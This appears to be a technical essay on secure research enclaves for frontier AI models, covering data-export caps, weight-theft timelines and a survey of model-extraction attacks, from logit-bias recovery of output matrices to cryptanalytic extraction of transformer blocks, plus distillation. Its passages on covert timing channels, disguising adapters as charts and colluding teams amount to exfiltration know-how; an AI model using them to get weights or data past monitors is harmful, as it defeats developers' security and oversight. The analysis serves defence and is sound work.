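Much of the disagreement comes from treating access and export as the same thing, although a program in an enclave can read far more than the researcher exports. There is still no shared working definition of access, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of a May 2026 event held by the British defence think tank. Apollo's demands concern access. It suggests that sensitive tests could run in isolated environments, and does not ask to export activations.

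The table compares the smallest export that would answer a fixed question to the fuller export a researcher might prefer. Sizes are for the example model and 2,000-token transcripts.

| Method | Access needed inside | Smallest useful export | Fuller export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing reasoning | Read the reasoning and restart from an edited version | Rates of covert action, a few bytes | Transcripts, 8 KB each |
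| Probing | Read activations | Share of turns flagged, a few bytes | Probe, 33 KB; activations, 66 MB per layer and transcript |
| Steering | Change activations | Rates with and without steering, a few bytes | Steering direction, 33 KB |
| Input gradients | Compute gradients | One score per token, 4 KB per transcript | Full input gradients, 66 MB per transcript |
| Fine-tuning | Train an adapter | Scores before and after, a few bytes | Adapter, about 105 MB |

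If researchers settle on a question beforehand, they do not need the fuller export to answer it with any of these methods. They also do not usually need to take a finished probe or adapter out of the enclave for it to be useful. A probe works on the activations of the model it was trained for, and an adapter works with its base model. The developer already has these models, so researchers can hand over the probe or adapter inside the enclave for the developer to use.

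Exploratory research is harder to fit into this arrangement. Even a chart on the researcher's screen is an export if the screen is outside the enclave. Someone who looked at 200 charts a day, at 100 KB each, would export 20 MB a day. That is tiny compared with a terabyte of weights, but a committee could not sensibly approve 200 unplanned exports one by one. Exploratory research is therefore a better argument for looser export rules than Apollo's headline experiments, whose results could all be reported as a handful of percentages.

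Larger exports can also help when researchers need to combine data. To find out whether two companies' models represent deception in similar ways, for example, they would need activations from both models on the same prompts. For a model as wide as the one in the example, one list of activations for each of 1,000 prompts comes to 33 MB. The companies could send these files to a third enclave and release only the comparison, but rival firms would have to agree on who ran that enclave and trust it with their data. Researchers may also want to export activations because the enclave lacks the software or computing power for their analysis, though a better-equipped enclave would solve that problem without an export.

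A harder problem arises months after a project ends, when a researcher may think of a new test or another group may doubt the original result. If the files in the enclave have been deleted and the developer has retired the model, activations saved elsewhere may be the only way to investigate. Keeping old versions of the model available, as Bucknall and Trager recommend, would reduce the need for such copies, as would storing the activations securely inside the enclave. But researchers would then depend on the company they were checking to preserve the evidence.

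## The case for limiting how much data leaves

Exploratory research produces too many charts for a committee to approve one by one, but a counter can add up their sizes. Exporting 20 MB of charts every working day adds up to about 440 MB a month, less than a two-thousandth of the example model's weights. Supporters of a data limit would cap the total and leave researchers fairly free to decide how to use it. Because weights are huge and most useful results are small, a cap can prevent the theft of a whole model without restricting most research. It does so even if nobody notices data hidden in a chart.

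A developer can count a file's bytes without opening it, so counting also avoids the EU code's restriction on analysing the outputs of external tests.

### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that a developer could protect model weights by capping its servers' total uploads. Weights are much larger than most secrets, such as source code or a dissident's emails, so the developer could set the cap low enough that even an attacker in complete control of the servers could not get the weights out. Enforcing one cap is also much simpler than securing every program on the servers.

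Greenblatt was writing about commercial servers, so the main uncertainty was whether customers' answers would fit under the cap. In one example, a future model with 100 TB of weights writes a short book for every person on Earth, a total of about 800 trillion tokens. To compress this text, the developer would keep one copy of a weaker model inside the data centre and another outside. Both copies make the same predictions about the next token, so the servers need to send only enough bits to correct them. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth as much as the weights.

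In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but the 0.1 figure looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights. Greenblatt, who disclaimed any security expertise, gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

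One part of the proposal closely resembles a research enclave. People who use the model heavily would work in an intermediate data centre next to the one holding the weights. One cap would limit data transfer between the two centres, and another would limit it between the intermediate centre and the outside world. Much of the data would never have to leave the local network.

Greenblatt also suggested putting several independent counters on the outgoing cable. If they came from different manufacturing processes, a single hidden backdoor would be less likely to compromise them all. The cable should support only slow uploads, in case every counter failed.

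### Limits at Anthropic and in the SL5 draft

Anthropic adopted a version of this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new measures and describes them as experimental. To introduce the controls, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems. It expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had badly compromised those systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

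The ASL-3 rules cover criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but not sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had stopped requiring protection against employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Greenblatt criticised this change in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*. An outside researcher who runs code in an enclave has much the same access as those employees. Anthropic's experience suggests that a large commercial service can operate with some form of data limit, but it is weak evidence that such limits would stop a dishonest researcher.

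The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that worked with security staff from AI companies, has a more ambitious target. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The group's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for keeping the weights in "Weight Enclaves" within a network that has no outside connections. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability work take place inside the enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if the thief went undetected.

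The draft does not specify a limit, because each organisation is supposed to set its own according to the model's size and the threats it expects. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the method depends on the model being much larger than the outputs its users need, and that developers need other controls if it isn't. They suggest saving bandwidth by combining results inside the enclave, removing the model's reasoning from its answers, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. They still want monitoring for hidden data, with the hardware limit as a backstop.

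The draft also contains an exception that could undo the limit in a research enclave. It requires transfers too large for the cable to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. Encryption protects a disk from someone who steals it in transit, but not from a dishonest recipient who has the key. An enclave that let researchers take disks away would also have to count the data on them toward the limit.

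Incoming data does not need the same limits. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes using data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. With a fast diode pointing inwards, researchers could bring in large datasets without opening a route out.

### The counting bound

The mathematical argument for a data limit is short. Suppose a thief exports n bits. There are 2ⁿ possible files of that length, and the recipient can turn each one into only one guess at the weights. If the weights could equally well be any of 2ᴺ possibilities, then

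P(all weights correct) ≤ 2ⁿ / 2ᴺ = 2ⁿ⁻ᴺ

Recovering N bits of incompressible information about the weights takes at least N exported bits. A thief who is 10 bits short has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of recovering all N bits. The form of the export makes no difference, since activations, charts and error messages are all strings of bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker cannot steal more than 10 GB of anything if only 10 GB leaves.

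A limit on exported data holds only if it counts all the information that leaves. A program can signal through the timing of its messages as well as their contents. If it could choose among 1,000 distinguishable moments in every second, it could send about 10 extra bits a second, or 3 MB a month. That is a negligible fraction of a terabyte of weights, but more than enough for a description of the architecture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that removes these timing signals, along with data hidden in the headers of network messages. Releasing exports at fixed times and in fixed sizes would also help.

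The data limit also has to count text shown on screens if anyone can film them. A screen showing 4,000 new characters every second would display 115 MB of text in an eight-hour day, and over 1 GB in nine such days. A rule against phones and cameras is therefore part of the data limit for an auditor who works at a screen and keyboard. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras and wireless devices from rooms where people can reach protected systems.

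N also depends on what the thief already has. If a closed model is a lightly fine-tuned version of a public one, the thief needs only the difference between them, which might be as small as a 105 MB adapter.

Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a few bits can convey when the recipient already knows a lot. Anthropic's small model Haiku attempted a problem and asked ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The larger model Opus answered them, and Haiku tried again. With those ten bits, Haiku corrected 72% of the number theory problems that it had got wrong and Opus had got right. However, there were only 12 such problems, and Haiku corrected 67% when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the figures were 7.9% with Opus's answers and 6.5% without. Opus could also see the correct solutions. Most of the improvement on the number theory problems therefore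 came from Haiku checking its own work, and the experiment is only modest evidence of how much ten bits can convey.

Counting all the data that leaves does not remove every risk. The bound applies to exact recovery of the weights, but a thief might accept an approximate copy that needs fewer bits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models how much sooner a thief could get compressed weights out. Small secrets fit easily under any practical limit, since even 1 GB would hold nine of the example model's adapters or 30,000 probes. It would also hold 125,000 transcripts, so preventing distillation requires a query budget too.

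### How long a theft would take

The time needed to steal the weights is

T = S / (uR)

where S is the size of the weights, R is the data limit, and u is the fraction of outgoing data that the thief controls. For a large commercial service the result is discouraging. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model's weights also take up about 1 TB. A thief who controlled all the outgoing data would need one day. One who controlled a tenth of it would need ten, and Greenblatt doubts that an attacker could use a large share without customers noticing strange answers.

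Spreading the service over many data centres reduces how much data leaves each one, but growth in use raises it again. A reader's comment on the same post estimates the output at 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day, for weights of 1 to 10 TB. The company cannot simply lower the cap, because the service's job is to send out text, as *Defending against model weight exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes.

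A research enclave has no customers, so its limit can be far lower than that of a system that serves them. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculated that 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to leave at 1 GB a day. The table shows how long the example model's weights would take to leave if a thief used the entire allowance.

| Data limit | Time to export 1 TB |
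|---|---|
| 1 TB a day, as for a large commercial service | 1 day |
| 1 GB a day | 2.7 years |
| 20 GB a month | 4.2 years |
| 1 GB a month | 83 years |

A limit of 1 GB a month is very safe for a single team, because exporting the model's weights would take 83 years and few developers would still care about them by then. It also allows a good deal of research, including the 440 MB of charts. But one layer's activations for only 15 transcripts of 2,000 tokens would use up a month's limit, and the activations for a thousand such transcripts, at 66 GB, would take five and a half years to export. Researchers who need that much data to train a probe would have to train it inside the enclave.

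Enforcing such a low limit with hardware alone would make exports slow. Spread evenly over a month, 1 GB is about 3,100 bits a second, so a 100 KB chart would take more than four minutes to appear. The enclave could instead use a faster cable and enforce the monthly limit in software. At a million bits a second, the chart would take less than a second. If someone disabled the software, they could export the weights in about three months, which would still give the developer time to notice.

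In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a related kind of monitoring on real AI chips. They tried to detect forbidden training runs from the traffic between machines, and found that a threshold of 1 MB a second separated training from ordinary use. That limit would be far too high to protect weights, since someone could export the example model at that rate in under 12 days. Their monitor took readings only every 15 seconds, which blurred short bursts, but this matters less for theft, where the running total is more important than the peaks. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the threshold, so an enclave would need to keep such internal traffic separate from exports.

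### Dividing a budget

The 83-year figure applies to one team. Twenty teams at 1 GB a month each would export 240 GB a year, nearly a quarter of the example model. If they colluded, each could take a different twentieth of the weights, and together they could export the whole model in 50 months without any team exceeding its limit. The enclave therefore has to track total exports for the model as well as for each team.

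That total should cover the model's whole period of use, because a thief can keep adding to the data already collected each time a monthly allowance resets. Suppose the developer caps exports at 5% of the weights' size, or 50 GB, over two years. Split among 20 teams, that is about 104 MB per team per month, a tenth of the original allowance and enough for only five days of charts. The developer could admit fewer teams, accept more risk, or provide a secure room where researchers can look at charts without exporting them.

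Thiergart and colleagues call for "bandwidth accounting" but do not say how to divide the allowance. One way is to count each export toward several totals and release it only if none would exceed its limit. The limits below are illustrative.

| Total kept for | Example limit | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Each person | 50 MB a month | Contain the damage from a stolen account |
| Each project | 100 MB a month | Stop one team from using everyone's allowance |
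| Each artefact type | 1 MB of probes a month; no adapters without special approval | Restrict files whose danger is out of proportion to their size |
| Each model version | 50 GB over its lifetime | Stop teams from pooling their exports |

The limits on artefact types are weaker than the others because a dishonest researcher can disguise an adapter as a chart. To enforce them, someone has to check what a file contains, which requires some of the judgement that a data limit was meant to avoid. The other limits need only the file's size and reliable records of who exported it and which model it came from.

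Keeping separate export totals for each model version can also understate how much a thief has taken. If a developer fine-tunes a model slightly and gives it a new name, most of the old weights may still be useful, so a thief could take half from each version. Closely related versions should share one total, and so should copies of the same model in different enclaves. Greenblatt suggests making the pieces harder to combine by regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons, which doesn't change its answers. A thief who can run code inside the enclave could put the neurons back in a standard order before each export, but would have to avoid attracting attention.

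If projects share one export allowance, one team might use up what others were counting on, or a developer might cite an exhausted allowance to block an embarrassing result. Reserving 1 MB per project for final results could prevent this. That is enough for a long paper and its tables, and 20 projects would need only 20 MB of the 50 GB.

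## Whether permitted queries reveal a model's parameters

If an enclave releases numbers from which anyone can calculate the model's weights, a thief can obtain the weights without exporting them directly. Logits are the clearest example. The model produces them by multiplying weights by activations, so a researcher who collects enough logits can work backwards to those weights. Many honest projects would ask for logits, and a reviewer at the airlock would find nothing hidden in the files.

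In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models this way for under $20, using only features that OpenAI offered its customers. Their method can recover only that layer, which is a single weight matrix. Other researchers have recovered every parameter of much smaller networks, and in 2026 they did the same for parts of a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

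### Why logits reveal a model's width

The last step of a language model, z = Wh, multiplies a vector h of d activations by a weight matrix W to produce one logit per token in the vocabulary. In the example model, d is 16,384 and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, so every list of 200,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 16,384 columns of W, with the activations as the weights, whatever the prompt.

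For example, suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two, and three prompts produce the activations (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

Someone who sees only the logits can notice that the third list equals the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists. The number of independent lists, called the rank, therefore stays at two, which is the model's width.

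For a real model, a computer finds the rank by singular value decomposition. Put n lists of logits side by side in a matrix Q. Since Q = WH, where H holds the activations for all n prompts, the rank of Q cannot exceed d. It equals d if W and H both have rank d, which requires at least d prompts. The decomposition writes

Q = UΣVᵀ

where Σ contains the singular values, which measure how far the data spread in each independent direction. For the toy model they are 10.9, 3.9 and 0, so the width is two. Rounding errors in a real model turn the zeros into small numbers, so Carlini and colleagues look for the biggest relative drop between neighbouring values.

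In tests on six public models, the estimated width was within one of the true width for five. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768. Rounding error hid the model's 11 weakest directions at its usual 16-bit precision, but they were detectable at 64-bit precision.

Releasing probabilities instead of logits doesn't help protect the parameters. Each token's log probability is its logit minus a constant shared by every token, so subtracting the average from each list of log probabilities removes the constant.

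### Recovering the output matrix

In the toy model, the first two lists of logits already amount to a version of W. Side by side, they equal W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix made of the activations for those prompts. In general the decomposition gives

UΣ = WG

where G is an unknown matrix with d rows and d columns. The logits alone can't reveal G, because

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

A different output matrix gives exactly the same logits if the activations fed into it change correspondingly. Carlini and colleagues prove that, at least for the usual transformer designs, the earlier layers can always be adjusted to produce those activations when G is a rotation. A thief might therefore be able to narrow G down to a rotation, but Carlini's team knows of no efficient way to do so. The team also points out that developers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, and only one version of the matrix would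 fit that format correctly. Finding that version is extremely hard in general, though perhaps not in every case.

The example model's output matrix holds 3.3 billion parameters, about 0.3% of the total, and G contains 268 million unknowns. To recover the matrix up to G, a thief needs 16,384 lists of logits, which nine transcripts of 2,000 tokens would supply. The lists contain as many values as the matrix and take up 6.6 GB at two bytes per value. A team with a data limit of 1 GB a month could export them in under seven months. Exporting all the weights at that rate would take 83 years.

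Learning only the model's width takes far less data. The thief needs logits for slightly more than 16,384 tokens on each of slightly more than 16,384 prompts, or about 540 MB. A team limited to 104 MB a month would finish in just over five months. So a data limit that protects the weights very well does little to keep the width secret.

### What the attacks recovered from OpenAI

OpenAI gave customers log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but never complete lists of logits. It also let customers add a number, called a "logit bias", to the logits of chosen tokens before the model computed its probabilities. Customers used this to ban words or enforce a format, for example.

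Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. Let R be the likeliest token after some prompt. Add a large bias B to token i, so that it enters the top five, and read off both log-probabilities, y. Their difference gives

zᵢ − z_R = (yᵢ − y_R) − B

One query can do this for four tokens at once, with R as the reference. Repeating it across the vocabulary gives all the logits for one prompt, apart from a constant. For the example model, that would take 50,000 queries per prompt and 819 million for the whole output matrix.

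The researchers had OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they found.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

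"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering the final-layer weight matrix only for OpenAI's ada and babbage models, and the researchers later deleted the data. After they corrected for G, the unknown linear transformation that separates the extracted matrix from the real one, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007. Random guesses had a typical error of about 0.02 in their tests on public models.

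In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) describe the same weakness, which they found independently. They collected nearly 6,000 lists from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated the width at 4,096 instead, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs could have raised the count. Their figure is therefore partly a guess, whereas Carlini and colleagues had an exact figure but could not publish it.

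Neither group thought the leak did much immediate harm. A model's width gives only a rough idea of its total size, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. They see the leak as partly beneficial, because the space of logits a model can produce acts as a signature. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the developer has probably retrained the output layer as well. An enclave could run this comparison internally and report whether the model that evaluators tested is the one on sale.

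### How providers closed the gap

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in ways that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. One suggested fix was to refuse queries that use logit bias and log-probabilities together, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the smallest bias that works reveals the logit. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, or about 12 billion queries for the example model's output matrix.

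Removing logit bias is a stronger defence. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete lists of logits without logit bias. A developer can also disguise the model's width by adding dummy columns to the output matrix and feeding them random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024, with little effect on its predictions.

These repairs protect an enclave only if they apply to its exports. A researcher who can run code next to the model doesn't need logit bias, because the code can read every logit directly. The attack on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct took up to 40 million queries, but an enclave that releases full logits would reveal as much in a few transcripts.

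### Recovering whole networks

Tramèr and colleagues gave this field its modern form in 2016, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which predicts a probability p from inputs x using

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

Every answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and bias b. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, so 101 well-chosen queries reveal it completely.

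Neural networks are harder because their layers are not linear. Many older ones use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and its sharp corner gives the weights away. Take a network with one neuron,

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 1)

The slope of f(x) is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 6 when x is above it. An attacker who finds the corner and measures the slope on each side learns that f(x) = 6 · max(0, x − 0.5). This is the same function, so it doesn't matter that the original 3 and 2 remain unknown.

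*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) turned this idea into a precise attack on networks with many neurons. It treats the weights like the secret key of a cipher that the attacker can test on chosen messages. The attacker moves along a line through input space, finds each corner by repeatedly halving the interval, and measures how the slope changes there in every direction. The change is proportional to one neuron's weights. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker subtracts its effect and starts on the next. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja put the number of queries at about 3 million for a network with 100,000 parameters.

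The slowest step was finding which side of its corner each neuron switches on, which took time exponential in the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time. Later attacks reached deeper networks. *Geometric Critical Point Screening* (Duan and Tang, 2026) credits *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) with the first recovery of an eight-layer network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to smooth activation functions, which have no corners.

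Some attacks now need only the label that a classifier chooses, such as "dog" or "car". An attacker can find the boundary where the label changes and measure its shape. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) questions whether a 2025 attack of this kind runs in polynomial time, as had been claimed. Labels also reveal less than logits do. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) explains that labels cannot determine the logits uniquely, because doubling every logit leaves every label unchanged.

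Defences have not lasted well. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defence built into training. It makes neurons' weights more alike so that an attacker struggles to tell the neurons apart. About a year later, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeated it by sorting the attacker's measurements more carefully.

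### How far the attacks have reached into transformers

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues listed several reasons why full recovery did not work on language models. Customers can enter only whole tokens, so they cannot change an input by a millionth and measure how much the output changes. Transformers also use attention, the step that mixes information between tokens, which existing attacks could not handle. Commercial models are far larger than any network researchers had recovered, and their outputs have limited precision.

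Several of these obstacles have since weakened. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) showed how to recover a simplified form of attention with a single "head", one of the parallel units that do the mixing, using a number of queries that grows with the square of the width. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) recovered attention with six heads, though each token was represented by only eight numbers.

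The largest result so far is from December 2026. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete block, which contains attention, two further weight layers or three, and the normalisation steps that rescale activations. The attack runs in four stages:

1. Send sequences for which the attention weights are known beforehand, and work out the combined effect of all the heads.
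2. Use single-token inputs to recover the layers that follow attention.
3. Subtract the effect of those layers from the block's outputs, and separate the individual heads.
4. Adjust all the recovered weights together until they reproduce the observed outputs.

The biggest block had 1.05 million parameters and took about 268,000 queries at most precisions. All 72 runs succeeded. The recovered block's outputs were almost identical to the original's at 64-bit precision and differed by at most 0.8% at BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Low precision therefore no longer rules out extraction. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) still gave reliance on 64-bit arithmetic as one reason earlier attacks would fail on its 16-bit image models.

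The attack was tested under conditions far from those of a working language model. The blocks had random weights and no positional encoding, which tells a transformer the order of its tokens. The attacker knew the architecture, could enter any list of real numbers instead of tokens, and saw every number the block returned for the last token. A language model stacks dozens of such blocks, and its users see only the last one's output. Zheng and colleagues say that another 2026 attack, by Lin and colleagues, recovered small models with several layers but needed 128-bit arithmetic and the final activations for every token.

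An enclave for interpretability research could supply some of the missing conditions. Steering a model lets researchers insert chosen numbers between two layers, and capturing activations lets them read what the next block returns. An interface that allows both and exports the results gives an attacker nearly the access that Zheng and colleagues assume. In a related setting, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used exposed activations to recover weights from two small language models for about $1, even though the system had shuffled the activations (*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*). Access to gradients can make extraction even easier.

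A data limit still protects the complete model, because no extraction method can recover more information than the enclave releases. The attack on the largest block used far more data than it recovered. Its 268,000 queries each returned 256 numbers, for a total of about 65 numbers per parameter. At that rate, recovering the example model would take some 130 TB of exports, far more than smuggling out the 1 TB of weights directly. Extraction is a greater danger to individual layers, and to models small enough to fit within the limit.

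### Rounding and noise

Rounding blurs the drop in singular values that reveals the width. Suppose small errors change the toy model's third list from (2, −1, 1, 3, 3) to (2.1, −1, 1, 3, 2.9). The third singular value rises from 0 to about 0.08, still far below the second, at 3.9. The errors hide the width only if they are large enough to obscure the model's real directions.

A rough calculation shows how coarse the rounding would have to be for the example model. Rounding to steps of size s adds errors with a standard deviation of about s/√12. With a vocabulary of V and n lists, the largest singular value that such errors produce is about

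(s/√12)(√V + √n)

For 20,000 lists rounded to the nearest 0.01, the rounding errors produce singular values of up to 1.7. If logits typically vary by about 2 and all directions are equally strong, the real singular values are around 1,000. Real models have some much weaker directions, which rounding would hide first, as it did in GPT-2 Small. But even rounding to whole numbers raises the errors' singular values only to about 170, and it can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of 2.7. Rounding coarsely enough to hide the model's width would therefore ruin most research on probabilities.

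Noman and colleagues found a similar problem when they used rounding to protect small ReLU networks. Rounding to 32 bits stopped the 2020 attack in all nine runs, because that attack depends on tiny changes in the output. They then designed one that takes larger steps and counts how many rounding levels the output crosses. It succeeded in all six runs at 20 bits, five at 18 bits and one at 16 bits. In a preliminary test on a slightly deeper network, it worked even at 8 bits, so these results don't establish a safe level of rounding.

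If the enclave adds fresh random noise to each answer, a researcher can repeat a prompt and average the answers to remove the noise. Removing ten times as much noise takes about 100 times as many queries, so a query budget could prevent this averaging. The enclave could also prevent it by adding the same noise whenever someone repeats a prompt, which would make published results repeatable. But noise spoils comparisons between nearly identical versions of a model, where the differences of interest are small.

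### Top-k and text-only outputs

Releasing logits for only the k most likely tokens, known as top-k output, works better than rounding. Each new prompt gives an attacker k known logits but adds 16,384 unknown activations. If k is 20, the unknowns outnumber the equations no matter how many prompts the attacker collects. This protection disappears if the attacker can use logit bias or choose which tokens to see.

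Restricting output to the top-k logits does not protect the prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits still revealed details of the input that the query had not asked about. An evaluator with secret test questions should therefore be careful about who sees the logits. Logits also help someone train a copy of the model, and returning only the top 20 may not prevent this.

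Text-only output hides the logits almost completely, because the attacker has to estimate each probability by counting how often a token appears. Measuring the logit of a one-in-a-million token to within 0.01 would take about 10 billion samples. Honest researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate how often a model would do something rare and dangerous.

| Limit on logits | Effect on recovering the output matrix | Research it spoils |
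|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 0.01 | Very little | Measuring tiny changes in output |
| Rounding to whole numbers | Hides the weaker directions | Most work on probabilities |
| Fresh noise | Takes more queries | Comparing similar versions, exact replication |
| Top 20, without logit bias | Blocks all known methods | Studying rare tokens, comparing full distributions |
| Text only, without logit bias | Blocks all known methods | Estimating rare behaviour, checking a model's confidence |

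Researchers can avoid most of these losses by analysing full logits inside the enclave and exporting a summary. For example, they could compare two versions of a model by exporting the average difference between the two versions' probabilities. They could find out how likely a model is to give a particular answer by exporting one log-probability per token, which comes to 4 KB for a 2,000-token transcript.

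Even these scores can leak the output matrix if researchers choose the answers. Someone could submit the same prompt 200,000 times, each time followed by a different token, and collect every logit one at a time. The enclave can prevent this by limiting how many different next tokens it scores after any one prompt. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar limit for commercial services but worried that attackers would open many accounts and that tracking everyone's queries would threaten privacy. An enclave with 20 known teams could enforce the limit more easily. A cap of 1,000 tokens per prompt, shared by all teams, would be far below the example model's width and still allow most tests with fixed answers. The developer should choose a round number that it would also use for other models, so that the cap does not reveal the width.

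## How many outputs it takes to copy a model's capabilities

A researcher who exports only text has almost no way to reconstruct the model's weights from it, but can still train another model on it. This practice, called distillation, is hard to stop at an airlock because the exports look like ordinary evidence. A transcript of a model solving a coding problem helps a reader judge the model, but it can also be used to train a rival's model to code. The danger depends largely on how many transcripts the rival needs. Published experiments have produced results with about a thousand, while the largest campaign Anthropic has described collected more than 13 million.

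### Text, reasoning and probabilities

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one in training the student. In the simplest form of distillation, a developer gives the teacher a prompt x, collects its answer y, and adjusts the student's weights to make that answer more likely. The loss for one answer is

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability the student gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.11. Developers use the same loss to train on ordinary text, so distillation needs no special software and no knowledge of how the teacher works.

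Many models now write out their reasoning, r, before they answer. If the distiller can get this reasoning, the loss covers it too:

L = −Σₜ log q(rₜ | x, r₁…rₜ₋₁) − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, r, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

A student model learns almost nothing about solving competition maths problems from a final answer such as "204". A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens shows what the teacher tried, where it found a mistake and how it checked the result.

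A distiller who can see the teacher's probabilities can use a richer loss, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made popular in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). With pₜᵢ for the teacher's probability of token i at position t, and qₜᵢ for the student's, it is

L = −Σₜ Σᵢ pₜᵢ log qₜᵢ

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and an untrained student gives each of them a third. For each token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, q − p, or −0.33, 0.09 and 0.24. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction, so the first rises and the third falls further than the second. A distiller who sees only text has to replace p with 1 for the token the teacher picked and 0 for the others.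 When the teacher picks the first token, as it usually does, the gradient is −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, so training lowers the second and third logits equally. About one time in eleven the teacher picks the third token, and training pushes the student towards the teacher's least likely option. These errors cancel out over many samples, but it would take about 2,200 answers to the same prompt to estimate the 67% to within a percentage point, whereas one list of the teacher's probabilities gives it directly.

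A student model learns more per query from probabilities than from text alone, but probabilities take up far more space. For the example model, 5,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each take up 40 MB as text and 4 TB with full logits. Releasing only the top 20 logits at each position reduces this to about 1 GB, at two bytes per logit and three per token ID. The top 20 tokens usually hold most of the probability, so a student can still learn much of what the full logits would teach it, even under a top-20 rule that protects the output matrix. However, matching probabilities token by token is easy only if the student uses the same vocabulary as the teacher.

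### Why a small export can be enough

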